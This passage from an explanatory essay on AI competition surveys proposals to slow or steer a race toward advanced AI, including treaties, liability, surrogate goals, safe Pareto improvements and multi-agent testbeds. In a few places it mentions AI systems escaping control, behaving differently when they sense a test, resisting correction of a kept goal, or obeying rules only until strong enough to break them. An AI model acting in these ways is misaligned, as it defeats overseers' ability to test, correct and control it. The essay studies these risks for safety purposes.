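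Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. But the plan might give China a reason to prolong the talks, because each month of them would bring it closer to the frontier.

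### Three ways to stop competition

Most of these proposals would slow the competition without ending it. Assadi describes three conditions that could let people choose their future instead. A world government could ban advantageous practices that people did not want. Strong multilateral coordination could let states do the same by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore competitive pressure and still survive.

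Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three conditions. If at least one is necessary, the chance of such a future is at least as high as the chance that none of them arises. Suppose each condition has a 50 percent chance of arising if the ones before it have not. The chance that none arises is then 12.5 percent. To bring this below 1 percent, each condition would need a chance of nearly 80 percent. These figures are only illustrations, as Assadi does not argue for particular probabilities.

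Some of these conditions would themselves create a singleton, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid one. A world government or treaty system that nobody could challenge is a singleton by definition. An institution that could find every data centre on Earth, including secret ones, and stop dangerous training there would already have much of the power that the contenders were racing to get.

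A strong treaty might therefore create a singleton earlier and by a different route. As in the bargaining models, the singleton's character would depend on who negotiated the treaty and what they could threaten at the time. An early treaty would at least be negotiated by people, while a later one might be a deal between AI systems whose goals nobody could discern. Even an early treaty could preserve the interests of a few governments and companies for a very long time. Assadi also warns that trying to stop competition from eroding people's values could increase other risks.

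*On the emergence of history's reins* describes a less centralised possibility. Many groups with different aims might become good enough at predicting harmful competition, and at cooperating to avoid it, that no single party would have to choose for everyone. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters could work this way. Under Bostrom's broad definition, such an arrangement could also be a singleton if the cooperation were strong enough to prevent any challenge to it.

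A lasting defensive advantage could keep the world divided among many powers, which would make premise 3 false. Governments can make their computers and power grids more secure, but they can't simply legislate a lasting advantage, because the overall balance between attack and defence depends largely on what future technology makes possible.

### The case for speed

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. He also argues that a careful company has more influence when it is ahead. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He finds that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

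He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still have some influence on others from behind. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, and that the safety standards it is racing towards are still far too low.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals can do and might attack because of a misunderstanding. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten this period and give everyone a clearer idea of the risks. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that fierce competition already makes companies neglect safety and security, and that this becomes more dangerous as AI improves.

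Kreps is concerned more with war between states than with what the winner of the race would want. Her argument also depends on the race being open, but competitors often have good reasons to hide their progress. A fast, secretive race would leave less time for misunderstandings to arise, but also less time to correct them.

### The danger of concentration

Many opponents fear that a slowdown would give too few people control of AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large labs can spread the fixed cost of audits and evaluators over a single family of models, while companies that make many small, specialised models can't. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that international rules could let foreign officials decide what American systems may say. It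 also recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears that now look exaggerated.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, sees the regulator as the weak point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

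Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the opposite concern about who would be in charge. He agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but doubts that the industry should set its own pace, especially with the leading company guiding it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI judges Anthropic by its lobbying, pointing out that the only federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

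Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. The Frontier Act would base its requirements on a company's revenue and resources. But an exemption leaves a gap, because small models that anyone can download and modify can be dangerous too. It also doesn't limit the regulator's power over large developers. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the waiting period. If the leading labs are only weeks apart, making one of them wait an extra month could decide which became dominant.

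## Can the effects of rivalry be steered?

Developers and governments could also accept that the rivalry will continue and try to change its outcome. They could train AI systems differently, change which systems succeed, or prepare for the bargains and threats that the systems may face. A measure may improve how contenders behave while they compete without changing how the winner behaves once its rivals are gone.

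### Training with unfamiliar partners

Agents that have practised only with one another often fail with new partners, so the usual remedy is to train each one with many kinds of partner. Weis and colleagues used this method to get agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent and half against simple programs with random habits, and the agent had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had. When the researchers took away the simple programs, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents learned to betray each other instead.

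Because this cooperation grew out of mutual extortion, the same training could also produce an exploitative agent. When the researchers froze one adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to take more than its share. A singleton would be in the new agent's position, since everyone else would have to adapt to it.

Other methods stop agents from relying on private conventions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two. Other-Play uses a game's symmetries, so that if two colours are interchangeable, an agent can't count on its partner to treat red as a signal. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners at different stages of learning. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents in a foraging game and found that only those trained with both varied partners and varied surroundings could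 cooperate with new partners in new places. But the players in these games want the same result, so success in them doesn't show that an AI would share anything with a rival.

### Changing what competition rewards

Another approach is to change the rules without changing the AIs. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Under the ordinary rules, every model made the selfish choice throughout. They then tried four changes: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players one another's records, letting a mediator choose for them, and letting them sign contracts. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition was much less effective when partners varied.

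In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 from defecting too. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

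Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate selection among the models, and found that selection increased cooperation under the new rules. Selection can therefore favour cooperative systems if someone enforces the right rules. But the models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices, so such rules might affect which contender wins, and how much damage the contest does, without giving the winner any lasting concern for others.

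Liability law, like the contract, makes developers pay for harm to others, which weakens one of the two causes of racing in Gan's model. Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a safety test, but doing so adds a 4 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, skipping the test would cost it $20 million on average, so it runs the test. But if it has only $200 million to lose, skipping the test would cost it $8 million on average, less than the $10 million it saves. The law could require developers to insure against damage they can't pay for themselves, but no insurer could cover the loss of the whole world, and courts couldn't collect damages from a singleton.

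Governments can also influence selection through what they buy. Suppose deceptive systems outsell equally numerous honest ones by 2 percent, and a government that makes 5 percent of all purchases starts buying only honest ones. The honest systems now have 52 percent of sales, so a fairly small buyer has reversed the advantage. This works only for traits the buyer can test. Government purchases can also select for the wrong traits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests, because an army may prefer developers that impose fewer restrictions.

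Rules on training with other models' outputs would affect what AI systems learn from one another. A ban on unauthorised distillation could stop a hidden fault in the leading model from spreading to models trained on its outputs, but it would also stop good traits from spreading and slow the developers who are behind. If, as ChinaTalk estimates, Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without help from American progress, an effective ban could bring the leader closer to a decisive advantage. A milder rule would let developers train on the outputs of one another's models but require them to record where their data came from. A developer that found a fault in one model could then trace which later models might have inherited it.

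### Compatible systems or a joint one

Torges describes two ways developers could prevent their AIs from failing to reach agreements. They could build one joint system, or separate but compatible ones, for example by agreeing on training environments, guidelines for the people who rate the AIs' answers, or how an AI should behave in high-stakes negotiations.

With a joint system, the partners would have no separate AIs that could bargain with each other, and it would be harder for a partner to back out. Torges tends to prefer this option, especially in a close race. But it might speed up development, and it would force the partners to settle whose goals the system served. If the system later became a singleton, people left out of the original agreement might never get a chance to change it.

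Making systems compatible is easier to arrange than merging projects. Once two developers have adopted the same standard, each loses by abandoning it, so the agreement needs little outside enforcement. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem. The International Space Station, Concorde and the physics laboratory CERN were joint projects mainly because the partners needed one another's money or expertise. Standards bodies could host the negotiations and let developers trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. However, even identical training procedures can produce AIs with incompatible ideas of a fair deal, because of random differences at the start of training. A common standard could also contain a flaw, which every system using it would then share.

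Torges argues that people may find it easier to agree now than their AIs will later, because people don't yet know who would gain. Suppose two developers must choose between two standards. One would give the first developer 4 and the second 2, the other would do the reverse, and both developers would get nothing if they chose different standards. If each knows which standard favours it, each has a reason to hold out for that one. If neither knows, each expects 3 from either standard and 0 from a failure to agree, so they can pick either one. Agreement should also be easier because people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the largest possible share.

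This argument is more convincing for companies than for countries. The lead among American developers changes so often that none of them can be sure whom a rule would favour in two years. But the United States knows it is ahead of China, and both know which of them has more computing power. Uncertainty is also risky, because a developer might unknowingly give up something enormous, and it won't last if AI systems get better at predicting who would benefit from each rule.

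Developers in a close race may also choose their designs before seeing their rivals' choices. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its design, but then the leader may not need an agreement.

### Redirecting a threat

Two AIs that can't agree might still be able to make their disagreement less destructive. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an AI's makers give it so that threats will target that goal instead of what the makers really care about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who wants the agent's money can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. If the agent refuses to pay and the threat is carried out, the result is a harmless metal sphere.

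*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has instructed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

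To add some numbers, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would do $500 of damage, and his agent gives in 60 percent of the time. Alice always carries out her threat if the agent refuses. With the ordinary threat, Bob loses on average

0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = $380.

With the surrogate threat, the second term disappears and Bob loses $180. Alice does as well as before, because she wins the market just as often and a refusal still costs her $100. She therefore has no reason to punish him for adopting the surrogate goal, as she might if he had sworn never to give in. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertisements.

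This requires the agent to respond to both threats in nearly the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do so in 101 scenarios. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training worked well, as did a three-step method in which the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the models with further training.

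The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and they could only give in or refuse. The threats were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a real opponent would choose the harmless threat. An opponent would do so only if it believed that the agent really had the surrogate goal. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side is likely to know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

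A surrogate goal doesn't stop an extortionist from profiting, so a ruthless contender could still become dominant by making threats. Baumann also notes that the agent would have a reason to drop its surrogate goal or replace it with another, and suggests making the agent value keeping the goal. An AI like this could win the rivalry and then continue trying to prevent platinum spheres from existing. That would probably take few resources, but an AI that insists on keeping one arbitrary goal might be harder to correct in other ways. Baumann's alternative is a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat.

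### Improvements that don't need agreement on what is fair

Surrogate goals are a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. In the notation of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), a function *f* turns the agents' original strategies *p* into new ones, f(p). The change is safe if

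uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every agent *i* and every possible *p*, where uᵢ is how well agent *i* does. The agents don't have to agree on what would have happened otherwise.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. A and B can each dare or swerve, and B can also concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0. B would never concede unprompted, because swerving is always better for it. Before they play, A and B sign a binding agreement that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and that the two slips will determine what they actually do. The table lists A's payoff first.

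| What they choose | Ordinary game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays it 3 out of the 8, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. These rules turn every payoff *v* in the ordinary game into 0.5v + 2.5. Each player therefore has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but no outcome is worse for either of them and most are better. A crash has to remain fairly bad, because otherwise both players would dare more often.

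Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size, with three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common, but it also tended to make choosing one harder, because each player could hold out for the version that paid it more. The original bargaining problem can therefore return in a milder form.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes another way these agreements could backfire. Two AIs might promise to accept the result of a simulated war if they can't agree on how to divide resources. Because failing to agree would then do less damage, each might demand 60 percent instead of 50. A rival that expected this would refuse to take part. To prevent this, each AI could prove that it demands no more from a rival that joins the agreement than from one that doesn't, but this requires a way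 to check what an AI would have done in other circumstances.

### Leaving it to a superintelligence

If these ideas are good, a superintelligence might discover them without help. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, which weakens the case for urgent work on such improvements. But skilled bargainers can still fail to reach a deal. Torges points out that the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to one over Cuba in 1962. He argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have done no better. By the time AIs are that capable, their training may also have fixed what they accept as fair or which threats they believe.

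DiGiovanni describes a sensible rule that could cause trouble later. To keep an AI under control, its developers might forbid it from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal, even if it clearly saw the benefit. The developers could add an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available, but an AI trying to escape control might abuse it.

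The order in which an AI adopts a surrogate goal and sets its demands may also matter. An AI that already has a surrogate goal wants to avoid threats against that goal, so it has a reason to make moderate demands. If it sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something harmless, it can be reckless, and its rivals may refuse to cooperate. A superintelligence that inherits such demands from an earlier system could be unable to undo them, even if it understood the problem perfectly.

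This is mainly an argument for keeping options open. Developers can avoid giving an AI demands or prohibitions that no later system could revise, without having to choose the best bargaining rule now.

### Treaties that machines enforce

AI might also make promises between states easier to believe. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. In the earlier bargaining example, A offered B a permanent quarter of the resources. If such agents controlled A's weapons, B could believe this offer even though A would soon be stronger, because the agents would refuse an order to take that quarter back.

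In Forethought's version, each country would have to verify that all the other's military and police AIs and robots followed the treaty. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its weights. At present, inspectors would mostly have to rely on tests, and a state might build robots that didn't follow the treaty in a hidden factory. Scale AI says it trained a military model, Defense Llama, on material that includes the laws of war, but a model that knows those laws can still follow an order to break them.

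Of all the measures here, this has the best chance of binding a contender after it wins, since the winner's own forces would refuse to break the deal. For the same reason, it could make a bad deal permanent. The treaty might protect two governments from each other but leave everyone else with no protection from either. An expiry date would limit the damage, but as it approached, each side would have to prepare for the other's machines to be free to attack.

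### Testing whole populations

Most safety tests examine one model at a time, so they miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact, such as the spread of cheating through a shared file. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* invites proposals for environments where many frontier agents can interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memories, budgets and ways to communicate. Researchers could use these environments to compare rules before anyone relied on them. For example, they could vary how agents negotiate or who audits them, and see whether power becomes concentrated or vengeful agents spread.

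Such an environment could also help settle how much early accidents matter, which the urn models and the small experiments on generosity leave open. Researchers could run the same population 100 times with small differences in the first few rounds. If every run ended in much the same way, early accidents would matter little, but if the runs reached very different outcomes and stayed there, the history of a real rivalry might matter a great deal.

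The foundation also wants researchers to work out when their results can be trusted outside the test, which may be the hardest part. Thousands of frontier agents are expensive to run, but cheaper stand-ins may behave differently. Internet access would make the test more realistic but also more dangerous. As in other tests, the AIs might realise they were being tested and change their behaviour.

Torges suggests tournaments between different developers' systems, or a requirement to test each new system with existing ones before release. Such testing could push later developers to make their systems compatible with earlier ones. It would also give every developer a reason to release first and make the others adapt to a standard that suited it. A developer could also use a realistic population of agents to produce better competitors, by selecting whichever agent extracted the most from the others.

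### The danger of deciding who may compete

Some contenders, such as Carlsmith's locusts, would never accept any of these arrangements. To prevent them from winning, somebody might have to stop people from creating them, or keep them too small to be a threat.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of this, but it also frightens him. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. An authority that decides which values may compete could become a tyranny. It might also be incompetent, or protect its friends from competition as guilds and monopolies do. Its mistakes would be hard to correct if it had banned the people and AIs most likely to point them out.

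Honest enforcement would produce mistakes too. Suppose one AI system in 1,000 has dangerous values, and a test catches 99 percent of the dangerous systems but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About ten harmless systems would fail the test for every dangerous one that did.

The restriction might not work, since competition inside the authority could change its own values. And if other agents turned into locusts gradually, the authority would have to decide how much ambition was too much.

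It is also uncertain how bad the alternative would be. Agents that wanted only to grow would still need enough intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and they might be conscious, curious or even varied. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks the danger of a terrible outcome is too great to allow unlimited competition.

Limits on conduct would be safer than limits on values. An authority could forbid any party to seize others' territory or make more than a set number of copies of itself, without restricting what it wants. Outsiders can check whether a party follows such rules more easily than they can check its values, and the rules give officials less room to punish opinions they dislike. But they would not protect against an AI that followed them only until it was strong enough to break them.
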